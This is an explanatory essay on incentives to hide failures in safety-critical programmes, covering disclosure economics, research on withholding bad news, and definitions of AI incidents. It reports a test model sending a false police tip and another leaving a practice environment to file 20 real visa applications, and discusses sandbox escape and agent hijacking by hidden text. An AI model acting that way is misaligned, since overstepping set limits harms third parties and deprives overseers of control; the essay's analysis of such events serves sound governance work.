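# Incentives to conceal failures in safety-critical programmes, and the disclosure of AI incidents

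## What counts as a concealed failure, and what counts as an AI incident?

A safety-critical programme is a long and costly project whose failure can kill people or cause large-scale damage. Such programmes produce missile forces, nuclear power stations, airliners, crewed spacecraft and new medicines, and regulators in several places now apply some of the same ideas to the most capable AI systems. Engineers run tests in these programmes because they expect some tests to fail. Problems arise when the people who learn of a failure have a stake in a follow-on decision, which is a pending choice that news of the failure could change. For example, a parliament may be about to vote on renewal, a regulator to sign a certificate, or a company to release a product or sell shares.

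Concealment means knowingly keeping a failure from someone entitled to know about it. People can conceal a failure by staying silent, delaying disclosure, labelling it misleadingly or leaving out the worst part. Arguments over whether an episode was a cover-up are usually about whether those accused knew of the failure or whether the people they didn't tell were entitled to know.

### From the test stand to the minister

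In an invented case, a company is building a rocket engine for a launcher that will carry crews, and in six weeks a minister will decide whether to pay for twenty more engines. In the last of three firings on the test stand, a valve in the oxygen line closes four-tenths of a second late, but the engine survives. Before the minister and then the public can learn about the valve, someone has to notice the late closure, recognise it as a failure, record it, pass it up to management, report it outside the company and publish it.

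Whether anyone notices depends on the instruments. If nobody fitted a position sensor to that valve, or the recorder sampled it only once a second, there may be nothing to see. A technician who reads only the summary page will find three completed firings.

Suppose an engineer notices the failure as a small kink in a pressure curve. She still has to decide what it is. Her colleague thinks it's sensor noise. The written pass criteria cover thrust and burn time but not valve timing, and the same kink appeared last month without consequences. By the end of the conversation, they have attributed the failure to a quirk of the test stand.

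If a tester is stubborn enough to write a problem down, it matters where she records it. An entry in the official test log gets a number, and someone eventually has to close it, but colleagues can acknowledge a remark in a chat channel without doing anything more about it.

Reports lose detail as they move up the organisation. The team leader tells the chief engineer that one valve "needs a look". The chief engineer's slide for the board lists the test campaign as complete, with one open item. The board hears that testing has finished, though nobody in the chain has lied.

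The company's contract requires it to notify the safety authority of any "failure" within ten days. A lawyer asks whether a valve that closed late has failed. Managers decide to wait for the full analysis, which will take two months, but the minister will decide in six weeks. Even if the company sends the notice on time, the authority may keep it confidential and publish a line about it a year later in a table of anomalies.

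Until the technician recognises the failure, it can go unreported only because of poor instruments or poor judgement. After that, one can ask what the technician did with the knowledge.

### Four things people call a cover-up

Deliberate suppression is the clearest form of concealment, as when a chief engineer deletes a log entry or tells a technician to keep quiet. Suppression needs the cooperation of everyone who knows about the failure, and it tends to leave its own evidence, such as a gap in the log's numbering or a resentful witness.

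A company can conceal a failure more easily by waiting until an important date has passed and then disclosing it in full. Outsiders find this hard to condemn because investigations take time and first accounts are often wrong. A useful test is whether the delay served any purpose other than getting past the date. If a company needs two months to find out why a valve closed late, it can still report the late closure before it knows the cause.

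A failure can be relabelled without changing any number in the report. The firing is called a "partial success", or the late closure is called an "observation", and a reader who doesn't have time for the appendix remembers the label. Some tests do succeed in part, and whether the label is honest depends mostly on whether the engineers set the pass criteria before the firing and then stuck to them.

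Choosing not to look for a failure is the awkward case. The managers leave the position sensor off for the next campaign because it gave trouble last time. Nobody then knows about any late closure, so strictly speaking nobody is concealing one, but the managers know they had a reason to look. Lawyers call the extreme form of this wilful blindness and sometimes treat it as knowledge. It is very hard for an outsider to tell whether the managers were avoiding bad news or saving the money a sensor costs.

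Honest late detection can look like concealment unless three dates are known: when the event happened, when someone in the organisation found it, and when the people affected were told. All three have been reported for a recent case in which a model being tested by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, dates the tip to July, Anthropic's detection of it to late September and its notice to the department to early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga cites Anthropic's statement that the tip was sent on 18 July and went undetected for 72 days. By those dates, nearly all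 the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so this was late detection rather than late disclosure. However, the dates come from the developer, and they don't explain why nobody found the tip sooner.

Lawful secrecy differs from concealment in who is kept uninformed. A navy may keep a missile's range from the public, a hospital may withhold a patient's name, and a software company may keep a security flaw secret until it has a fix. None of this is concealment if the regulator, minister or committee with a right to the information has it. Cases are harder when secrecy rules also keep information from people who are about to make a decision. Critics attacked the British government on this ground for its silence about the failed Trident missile test of 2016, which took place a few weeks before Parliament voted to renew the submarines.

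### The decision still to come

Embarrassment is a weak motive for a cover-up, although it is the one people usually cite. News of the late valve will embarrass the company about as much in March as in January, or more if somebody else reveals it. A manager who expects the truth to come out eventually would therefore avoid little embarrassment by withholding it.

A follow-on decision changes the incentive to conceal a failure because it has a date. Before the minister signs, the news could lose the company an order for twenty engines. Afterwards, the ministry has committed its money, the factory has hired people, and reversing the decision would embarrass the minister too. A short silence may therefore be very valuable even to someone who fully expects to be found out. Delaying the news or describing the failure in mild terms will often be enough to get the organisation past the date, with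 far less legal risk than deleting a log.

The same date makes the news most useful to the person it might be kept from. A minister who learns of the valve in week five can ask for another firing, but in week seven she can only ask for an explanation. AI developers face similar decisions whenever they release a model, and some face larger ones. Anthropic, for example, filed papers in October 2026 for a planned public share offering, according to the news photograph that runs with Hoefer's article.

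### Telling the authorities and telling everyone else

Reporting means telling a regulator or other designated body, often in confidence, while disclosure means telling the affected party or the public. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, makes a slightly different distinction. It contrasts incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, with information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

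A company can report a failure to the safety authority without anyone disclosing it to the public, as when the authority files the valve notice in confidence. A failure can also be disclosed without the company reporting it, as when the technician calls a newspaper. There are good reasons to keep reporting and disclosure separate. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine US industries and distinguished systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold someone accountable. They argue that few systems manage both, because people report less when they expect to be fined for what they report. Hoefer similarly argues that when an AI developer gives a candid account of what broke and what its engineers knew at the time, the account helps a plaintiff as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next event.

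The late valve hurt nobody, but it was a failure because it didn't do what the design required. It was also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim place near misses in a sequence that starts with a hazard, a flaw in the system such as the worn valve. Firing the engine with that valve creates a situation, in which the flaw comes into contact with the outside world. The result is either a near miss, as here, or a harm event, such as an explosion on the stand.

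Near misses matter to the study of concealment because they are easy to conceal. A valve that operates late shows up as a line in a data file owned by the organisation that stands to lose the contract, whereas an explosion has witnesses.

### Two ways to define an AI incident

AI developers learn much of what they know about their systems' failures from tests. Some of these tests are simulations, in which a model or other stand-in replaces some or all of the real system or its surroundings. A live test runs the real system in real or near-real conditions and can have real consequences. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an AI system under test away from real systems.

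Whether what happens in those settings counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. Wei and Heim found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that many national regulators look to, does not.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the OECD's version after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident in their sense is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

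- injury or other damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI incident is broad. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, and a system can cause an incident while its developer is still building it, for instance if training on proprietary material infringes copyright. Deaths and other grave harms make an incident "serious", and Perset and Aranda reserve "disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may stretch its capacity to cope. An incident requires harm. An event that could plausibly have led to an incident is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI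 incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out a common form for reports, keeps both definitions.

US agencies approached the problem through computer security, which had long focused on who attacked what. At the NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) presented a working definition in which the AI system was the victim or target. Five months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a category for the reverse case, the "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This voluntary document uses "super intelligence", the current administration's term for advanced AI.

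A control incident occurs when an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted. An unauthorised payment can be a control incident without any hacking. An event can also count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A control near miss stops short of a control incident but carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent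 risk" of one.

Applied to a few made-up events, the two definitions come apart quickly.

| Event | OECD definition | October 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic model does its assigned task, misses a tumour, and the patient dies | Serious AI incident | Not a control incident |
| An attacker's hidden text makes an agent leak customers' medical records | AI incident | Not a control incident, since an attacker instructed the agent |
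| An agent under test gets out of its sandbox and harms nobody | AI hazard, if harm was plausible | Control incident |
| An agent tries to get out and a filter stops it | AI hazard, if harm was plausible | Probably a control near miss |
| An agent spends its operator's money without permission | AI incident | Control incident, if significant |

A real episode falls near the third row. According to Hoefer, Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The episode doesn't clearly involve any of the OECD's four harms, so "hazard" is the likelier label, but the model plainly crossed from a simulation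 into a live government process. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident, and he seems right, judging by the wording.

The study of concealment needs both tests, so a working definition of "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it. (The "critical safety incident" of US state laws and the "serious incident" of the EU's AI Act are narrower.) Under the harm test alone, a developer would have no incident to conceal if its model left its sandbox but did no damage. The control test covers that event, but it depends heavily on the developer's own account. The operator sets the limits, holds the logs and first judges whether an action was "significant", and an operator who sets few limits will have few control incidents to declare. The agencies also include implicit limits, but this helps only partly because someone still has to say what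 those limits were.

The exclusion of attacks has also drawn criticism. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the definition leaves out cases where an agent is hijacked through hidden text, although the affected company suffers the same damage. He has an interest, since his firm works for potential victims, but the boundary does give a developer a reason to prefer one explanation over another. It may take weeks of reading logs to establish whether an agent acted unprompted or followed an instruction planted by an outsider, and in the meantime the developer chooses how to classify the event.

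## When does hiding a failure pay?

In the invented case of the late valve, the engine company has six weeks before a minister decides whether to order twenty engines. Suppose the order is worth V to the company. The minister will approve it with probability a0 if she never hears about the valve, and with a lower probability a1 if she does. If the company says nothing, the failure still comes out with probability q, and the company then loses L in fines, lawsuits and lost business.

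On average, disclosing is worth a1V to the company and hiding is worth a0V − qL. Hiding therefore pays when

V(a0 − a1) > qL

The left side is what the company would lose if the minister knew about the failure when deciding, and the right side is what it expects to lose if the truth comes out later.

If V = 100, a0 = 0.9, a1 = 0.6 and L = 100, disclosure costs the company 30. Hiding the failure costs 20 on average when q is 0.2 and 40 when q is 0.4, so it pays only when q is below the break-even point of 0.3.

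This sum assumes that the company cares only about average gains and losses, that disclosure harms it only by lowering the chance of approval, and that it keeps the order if the concealment is discovered later. If the minister would cancel the order, L must include its value. The sum also leaves out conscience, which presumably stops some people from hiding failures even when hiding them would pay.

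Even so, the inequality explains why the motive to hide is strongest for the news the minister most needs. The gap between a0 and a1 is widest for a failure that would change her mind. The inequality also explains why delay is so attractive. A company that plans to publish the week after the decision has a q of 1, but its L is only the penalty for being late. If that penalty is 15, the company is still 15 better off than if it had disclosed promptly.

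The person who decides whether to report a failure is usually a manager, whose own q and L may be much smaller than the company's. Suppose approval is worth 10 to him in bonus and promotion. With the same approval probabilities, silence gains him 3. He expects to change jobs within a year, so he sees only a 0.1 chance that the failure will surface while anyone can still hold him responsible, which would cost him 10. His expected cost is only 1, so he stays silent. If the failure has a 0.4 chance of coming out eventually, his silence leaves him 2 better off and costs the company 10.

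### Why silence should be suspicious

So far the minister has taken silence at face value. A more suspicious minister would notice that the company had published two of its three firings and would ask about the third. If she treated silence as a sign of bad news, a0 would fall and the company would gain less by hiding.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom took this reasoning to its limit in separate papers in 1981. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. Employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the midpoint of the rest, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing. Once they do, the midpoint of the silent group falls to 2.45, and students above that level reveal their grades too. This process,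 which economists call "unravelling", continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing.

If unravelling worked on the minister, the company would gain nothing by keeping quiet about the valve, however small its chance of getting caught. But in the example of students and employers, unravelling works only if employers know that every student has grades, students can reveal them truthfully at no cost, and employers draw the right conclusion from silence.

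Disclosure often costs a firm something. The engine company's pressure curves, for example, might help a competitor. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that even a fixed cost stops unravelling partway. Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and disclosing it costs c. If firms below some threshold T stay silent, outsiders value a silent firm at T/2. A firm at the threshold is indifferent between silence and disclosure, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, firms withhold every value below 0.2.

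*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies similar logic to the age of information. In its model, firms with recent observations pay to certify them, while firms whose observations are old enough stay silent. A buyer who hears nothing about a system's latest test might reasonably wonder whether the test is old.

People may also be too slow to suspect silence. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders revealed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. A minister who buys rocket engines once a decade gets very little feedback, and so may make the same mistake.

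### When there might be nothing to disclose

Companies can also stay silent because they have no news. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings if released, since they can't be protecting trade secrets. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to release. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended this model in 1988.

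The threshold takes only a few lines to derive. Again let a firm's value be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability u, the firm has no test result and can't prove that it has none. Otherwise it knows its value and can reveal it truthfully for free. Suppose that firms with results stay silent when their value is below T. The silent firms are then a mixture:

- a share u of all firms has no result, and their average value is 0.5;
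- a share (1 − u)T is hiding a result, and their average value is T/2.

The average value of a silent firm is therefore

[0.5u + (1 − u)T²/2] / [u + (1 − u)T]

A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between revealing T and getting the average value of a silent firm, so the two must be equal. Rearranging gives

(1 − u)T² + 2uT − u = 0

and the positive solution is T = √u / (1 + √u).

A firm that is informed with probability 0.5 (u = 0.5) withholds values below about 0.41, while one that is informed with probability 0.9 (u = 0.1) withholds values below about 0.24. As u approaches zero, so does the threshold, and full unravelling returns.

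About 21 in every 100 firms hide a result when half of firms are informed, and about 22 do when nine-tenths are. The number barely changes because the larger number of informed firms offsets the narrower range of results they withhold. But an outsider can infer much more from silence in the second case, when about 68% of silent firms are hiding a result, compared with about 29% in the first.

In the valve case, u is the chance that nobody at the company recognised the failure, and the minister has no way to judge that chance. A company that noticed such a failure can stay quiet more easily because other companies really have missed one.

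Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug development, where trials produce verifiable results at times outsiders can't predict. The model is less suitable when managers obviously have the information, and disclosure costs probably explain more of the silence in those cases. Safety tests seem closer to drug trials, at least when outsiders don't know the test schedule.

He also notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. Marinovic and Varas (2016) studied the fear of lawsuits in *No news is good news*. In their model, firms that may be sued for withholding bad news also announce good news less often. The threat of a lawsuit makes silence less suspicious, so a firm with good news has less need to prove it. They still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information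 to investors.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that unravelling will happen without help. In its model, full disclosure and partial disclosure can both be equilibria, in which no firm would gain by changing course alone. When both are possible, full disclosure survives only because everybody expects the market to assume the worst about a silent firm. The paper shows that this expectation fails a standard test of whether some silent firms could overturn it with a credible message.

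### Paying for bad news

The engine company could change its manager's incentives by rewarding him for an early warning. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what such a reward would cost. In their model, a principal, such as an owner or a minister, hires an agent to run a project but can't see whether he works hard. The agent then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and reports this to the principal, who may be able to cancel the project in response.

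If she can't cancel the project, she doesn't have to pay him extra to report bad news. She pays him a bonus only if the project succeeds, so his report doesn't affect his pay and he has no reason to lie. She can still use the information, for instance by licensing another company's technology as a fallback, as long as she lets the original project finish.

If a project is cancelled, nobody learns how it would have turned out, so an agent who worked hard and had bad luck looks the same as one who did very little. An agent who reports bad news also loses any chance of the success bonus, so the principal has to pay him something for reporting it. But that payment also rewards an agent who didn't work hard, so the principal has to raise the success bonus as well.

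An invented example using their formulas shows roughly how large the effect is. If the agent doesn't work hard, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of one-half. If he works hard, he gets the better of two such draws, which averages two-thirds. Working hard takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay. When cancellation is impossible, a success bonus of 6 is just enough to make him work hard, because it raises his expected pay by one-sixth of 6, or 1. The principal then expects to pay two-thirds of 6, or 4, on top of the agent's basic wage.

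| When the principal cancels | Bonus for success | Payment for admitting bad news | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| If the chance of success is below 1 in 4 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| If the chance of success is below 1 in 2 | 12 | 6 | 8.5 |

If success and failure would bring equal gains and losses, the principal would like to cancel every project with a less than even chance of success. But doing so more than doubles what she can expect to pay. Levitt and Snyder show that when she wants hard work, she does better by committing in advance to let some projects continue even though they are likely to lose money. If she can't make that commitment, the agent knows she will cancel any project that looks likely to lose money, and in some cases she is better off not asking for early warnings. Ministers will often be in this position, because it is hard for them to promise to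 ignore bad news.

These results depend on the agent being indifferent to risk and on his pay having a floor. In the model, the principal also bears all the losses, so the results don't justify continuing a project that might kill passengers. The useful idea for a safety-critical programme is paying the agent to admit bad news. A flat salary would also remove his reason to hide it, but also his reason to work hard.

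Another option is to get the information from people who were not involved in the project. Levitt and Snyder give independent auditors as an example, but they add that an auditor who later discovers his own mistake has the same reason to hide it as the agent has to hide a failure.

### Lower penalties for those who come forward

A regulator can also discourage hiding by treating self-reporters leniently. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which an authority detects only some harmful acts. Suppose the authority detects one in five and fines the offender 100. An offender who stays silent then expects to pay 20. If the authority charges those who come forward slightly less than 20, they will report, and the rule will deter harmful acts almost as well as before. The authority saves the cost of finding offenders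 who report, and they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

The reasoning assumes that offenders know what they have done and that the authority can detect some acts on its own. If it detects none (q = 0), offenders who stay silent face no fine, so no discount on the fine will persuade anyone to report.

A follow-on decision makes leniency less effective because the penalty is no longer the only cost of reporting. Suppose, as before, that the engine company's report reaches the minister and costs the company 30 in expected orders. If the regulator also fines self-reporters an amount r, reporting pays only when 30 + r is less than qL. With q = 0.4 and L = 100, reporting pays if the fine is below 10. With q = 0.2, reporting doesn't pay even with a complete pardon, because it costs 30 and hiding costs 20. The same problem applies to proposals for an AI safe harbour, a rule that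 shields prompt and honest reporters from some penalties.

The regulator could avoid this problem by keeping the report from the minister. The company would then lose nothing by reporting, and the regulator would learn about the valve. However, the minister would decide without knowing about it, so confidential reporting can help regulators learn about failures but leave decisions less informed.

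Liability can also discourage companies from investigating properly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that might suggest negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

### Deciding not to find out

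Companies choose which tests to run, although the analysis so far has taken the test as given. A duty to disclose the results can give them a reason to run fewer tests. Avoiding results in this way is called strategic ignorance.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test the quality of their own products. They found that a seller will skip testing only if disclosing the results is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and got a bad result, so the seller does best to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and every seller complies, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. They then treat the product as average, which the seller can accept.

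Their analysis assumed that testing was free. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, instead gave each firm its own cost of learning how much harm its product would cause. They found that a duty to disclose always makes this knowledge less valuable to the firm, because the firm can no longer keep bad results to itself.

The numbers from Dye's model can illustrate the point. When half of firms have results and disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish a value above 0.41 and hide a lower one. Outsiders will value it at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 if it doesn't test, so the test is worth about 0.17. Under a duty to disclose, outsiders value tested and untested firms alike at 0.5 on average, so the test is worth nothing. (In Polinsky and Shavell's model firms can adjust their prices to the result, so testing keeps some value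 under the duty.)

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition for telling which. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers every result that firms have and stops them from unfairly suspecting firms that never tested. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them get good results that they publish.

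The model's conclusions also depend on who pays for harm. If courts hold firms liable only for negligence, the conclusions hold, because firms in the model take enough care to avoid liability. If firms must compensate every victim in full, however careful they were, buyers no longer need to know the risk and the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome. This second result may not apply to fatal accidents, because it is hard to imagine fully compensating the families of a dead crew.

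Two other assumptions matter more for safety-critical programmes. First, the state must have some chance of finding out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state, unlike private auditors, can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. If it couldn't, a firm could test in secret and claim ignorance. Second, the firm in their model can't use a test result to make its product safer. An engine company tests largely to stop its engines from exploding, so a duty to disclose would probably discourage testing less than the model implies. The effect should be strongest for tests that mainly document a danger the company doesn't plan to fix.

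Polinsky and Shavell argue that requiring tests as well as disclosure would solve the problem if regulators could control testing perfectly, but regulators know too little to do that. They cite US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to fire but not the toxicity of the smoke.

Courts can also penalise ignorance directly through the doctrine of wilful blindness. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which tries to define what a company knows when its software holds much of the information, gives the example of a senior manager who tells a compliance team not to run new checks until the next scheduled audit. It would similarly treat a company that deliberately avoids simple validation steps that would reveal an AI model's flaws. This makes not looking riskier, but only where someone already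 had good reason to suspect a problem, so a company that never develops the suspicion is much safer.

### Models of AI developers

Researchers have begun to build parts of this theory into models of the AI industry. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes unravelling as often incomplete in practice and argues that AI suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. One condition in its market experiment uses partly informative labels to imitate this. Such partial disclosure may be harder to see through than the silence in Dye's model, because readers of a long safety report must notice that a result is missing before they can become suspicious.

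*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) comes closest to modelling the right-hand side of the inequality. It represents AI vendors' duty to report incidents by two quantities, the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form and the scale of the enforcement that follows. In the model, vendors put more effort into reducing risk as the product of the two rises, unless they are already doing all they can. A duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up therefore achieves little, even if the penalties look severe. But the model takes the first quantity as given, whereas a developer that hides incidents is trying to lower it.

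The probability of exposure also depends on whether anyone checks. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a game between regulators, developers, users and a "commentariat" that can investigate developers' claims. Whether the commentariat investigates depends on its own payoffs, so developers can't assume a fixed chance of exposure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how companies compete under AI evaluations, instead generates incidents at random, with a base rate of 20% per round that changes with spending on safety. The paper lists whistleblower disclosures and regulators' discovery of hidden failures among the things it doesn't model, so it can't show when a developer would gain by hiding an incident.

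For an AI developer, u in Dye's model is the chance that the company has no incident or bad test result to disclose. Outsiders will struggle to estimate u when the developer runs the tests and keeps the logs. Anthropic said nothing in August about the false police tip, which by its own account it hadn't yet detected. If it had known and stayed silent, the police couldn't have told the difference.

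## Do people inside organisations hold back bad news?

The manager in the engine-company example stays silent about the valve because an approved order would bring him a bonus and a promotion. Psychologists have found that people also hesitate to pass on bad news when they have no such reward at stake.

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect in 1970, from keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, a student waiting in a laboratory learned of a telephone message for another participant who hadn't arrived yet. The message was that there was either good or bad news for that participant. When the participant arrived, the researchers recorded how much of the message the student passed on. Students passed on good news more readily than bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design aimed to exclude other explanations: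 how the recipient had treated the messenger before, any role that connected them, the messenger's own link to the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports experiments in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important. The finders did not know the addressees, so they were very unlikely to be protecting a relationship.

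People may hold back bad news because they don't want to look bad. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, tested this by varying whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. Participants were more reluctant to share bad news than good, but the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a concern for appearances. If people soften bad news partly to avoid upsetting the recipient, protecting messengers from punishment won't remove all of their reluctance.

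### How software managers report on their projects

Software projects provide evidence from closer to the workplace than a student passing on a telephone message, because they often run into trouble and someone usually has to write regular status reports on them. Mark Keil, H. Jeff Smith and two colleagues summarised their own research on these reports in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014). Four of the studies give an idea of the range.

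| Participants | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 experienced software project managers | How often their status reports were biased | 60% of the time, and more than twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism |
| About 250 team members on state government projects | Their personalities, work climate and reporting practices | Risk takers and people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport, as were people in units that supported self-interested behaviour |
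| 162 professionals in the US and 192 in Singapore, all taking evening master's classes | How national culture affected silence | The Americans were more sensitive to their work climate and to promised rewards for accurate reporting |
| 60 students | How they judged a negative report after learning about the person who wrote it | The writer's credibility affected whether they thought the report was relevant |

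The first row implies that more than 40% of reports made the project look better than it was. A reader can't correct for this by treating every report as too optimistic, because some managers biased theirs to make the project look worse.

Researchers often study why people don't report serious flaws by describing an invented project and asking participants whether they would report its problem. Participants were less willing to do so if they had caused the problem themselves. In one comparison, Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside supplier, but South Koreans were not. Project managers also said they would be less truthful about a project that a senior manager had long championed. People with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report a defective product when it could hurt someone.

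Participants were also less likely to report a problem if they thought there was enough time to fix it. Delaying a report is sensible for small faults, but it can turn into concealment without anyone planning it. Suppose the engineer at the engine company believes she can fix the valve in four weeks, so she waits to report it. The repair takes eight weeks, and by then the minister has ordered the engines.

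These studies record what people say they would do. A participant who chooses to report the flaw doesn't have to face an angry vice-president afterwards, so the answers may overstate how candid people are at work. One person whom Keil and colleagues interviewed had written many reports and escalated problems as far as possible. The managers took this person to lunch, expressed their appreciation and said they no longer needed the person's help.

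Surveys about real projects avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, and their findings are similar. Project managers misreported more when they trusted the executive in charge less, and they reported more optimistically when that executive had more power over their careers. But surveys can't establish whether the distrust or the misreporting came first. A manager who has misled an executive may later explain it by saying that the executive couldn't be trusted.

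Levitt and Snyder suggest getting information from independent auditors, but this also looks harder in practice than in their early-warning model. In several cases among state government managers who reported to an IT oversight board, project staff tried to hide the project's true status when auditors asked questions. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and asked more questions, which made the staff more defensive. These cases show that auditing can backfire, but not how often, and oversight boards probably audit troubled projects more closely to begin with.

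Even an honest report may achieve little if the person who receives it doesn't want to hear it. Auditors told the researchers that executives often played down or ignored their warnings. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, failed at its launch in October 2013. Outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials had heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said that Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. If so, the warning had reached the White House but not Congress, which had the power to oversee the project.

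### When more depends on the answer

Few of these studies vary the value of the follow-on decision, the most important factor in the model of when people benefit from hiding bad news. They vary who caused the problem, how long there is to fix it and who the boss is. A researcher could test the model more directly by showing two groups the same flaw and telling only one that a large order depends on the next report.

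The closest survey evidence comes from *Biased project status reports* (2009), which surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems in government agencies. They were more likely to bias their reports on large projects, important projects and projects with weak controls. This is consistent with people hiding more when more is at stake, but important projects also attract powerful sponsors, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

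J. Scott Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977) describes a role-play with much higher stakes. Groups of participants played managers at a company that sold a dangerous drug called Panalba. None of the 57 control groups would take the drug off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. Yet 97% of people who answered a separate questionnaire called that decision irresponsible. The contrast suggests that people judge a decision differently when they have a company's interests to defend.

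Participants in the Panalba case had to decide whether to act on bad news, not whether to share it, so the result doesn't measure concealment. It is some evidence that knowing about a lethal danger isn't enough to make managers put safety first. But no real patients or profits depended on the choice, so participants may have acted as the ruthless executive they thought the exercise called for.

### Putting more money into a failing choice

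Managers may keep backing a failing project because they chose it, as well as because they would profit from its success. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested this in a role-play with 240 business students. Some students chose which of two divisions of a company should get extra development money, while others learned that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw how the chosen division had performed and split a second sum between the two. When that division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it far more money than those who had not. Staw called this "escalating commitment".

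Attempts to repeat the finding have given mixed results. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) found no escalation among students responsible for a choice that had gone badly, the condition in which Staw had seen the effect. The largest failure to replicate with a fully described design is *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), which analysed 365 Polish-speaking participants using a translation of Staw's materials. Participants divided $20 million between the two products and gave more to whichever was doing better. Having made the first choice themselves made no measurable difference.

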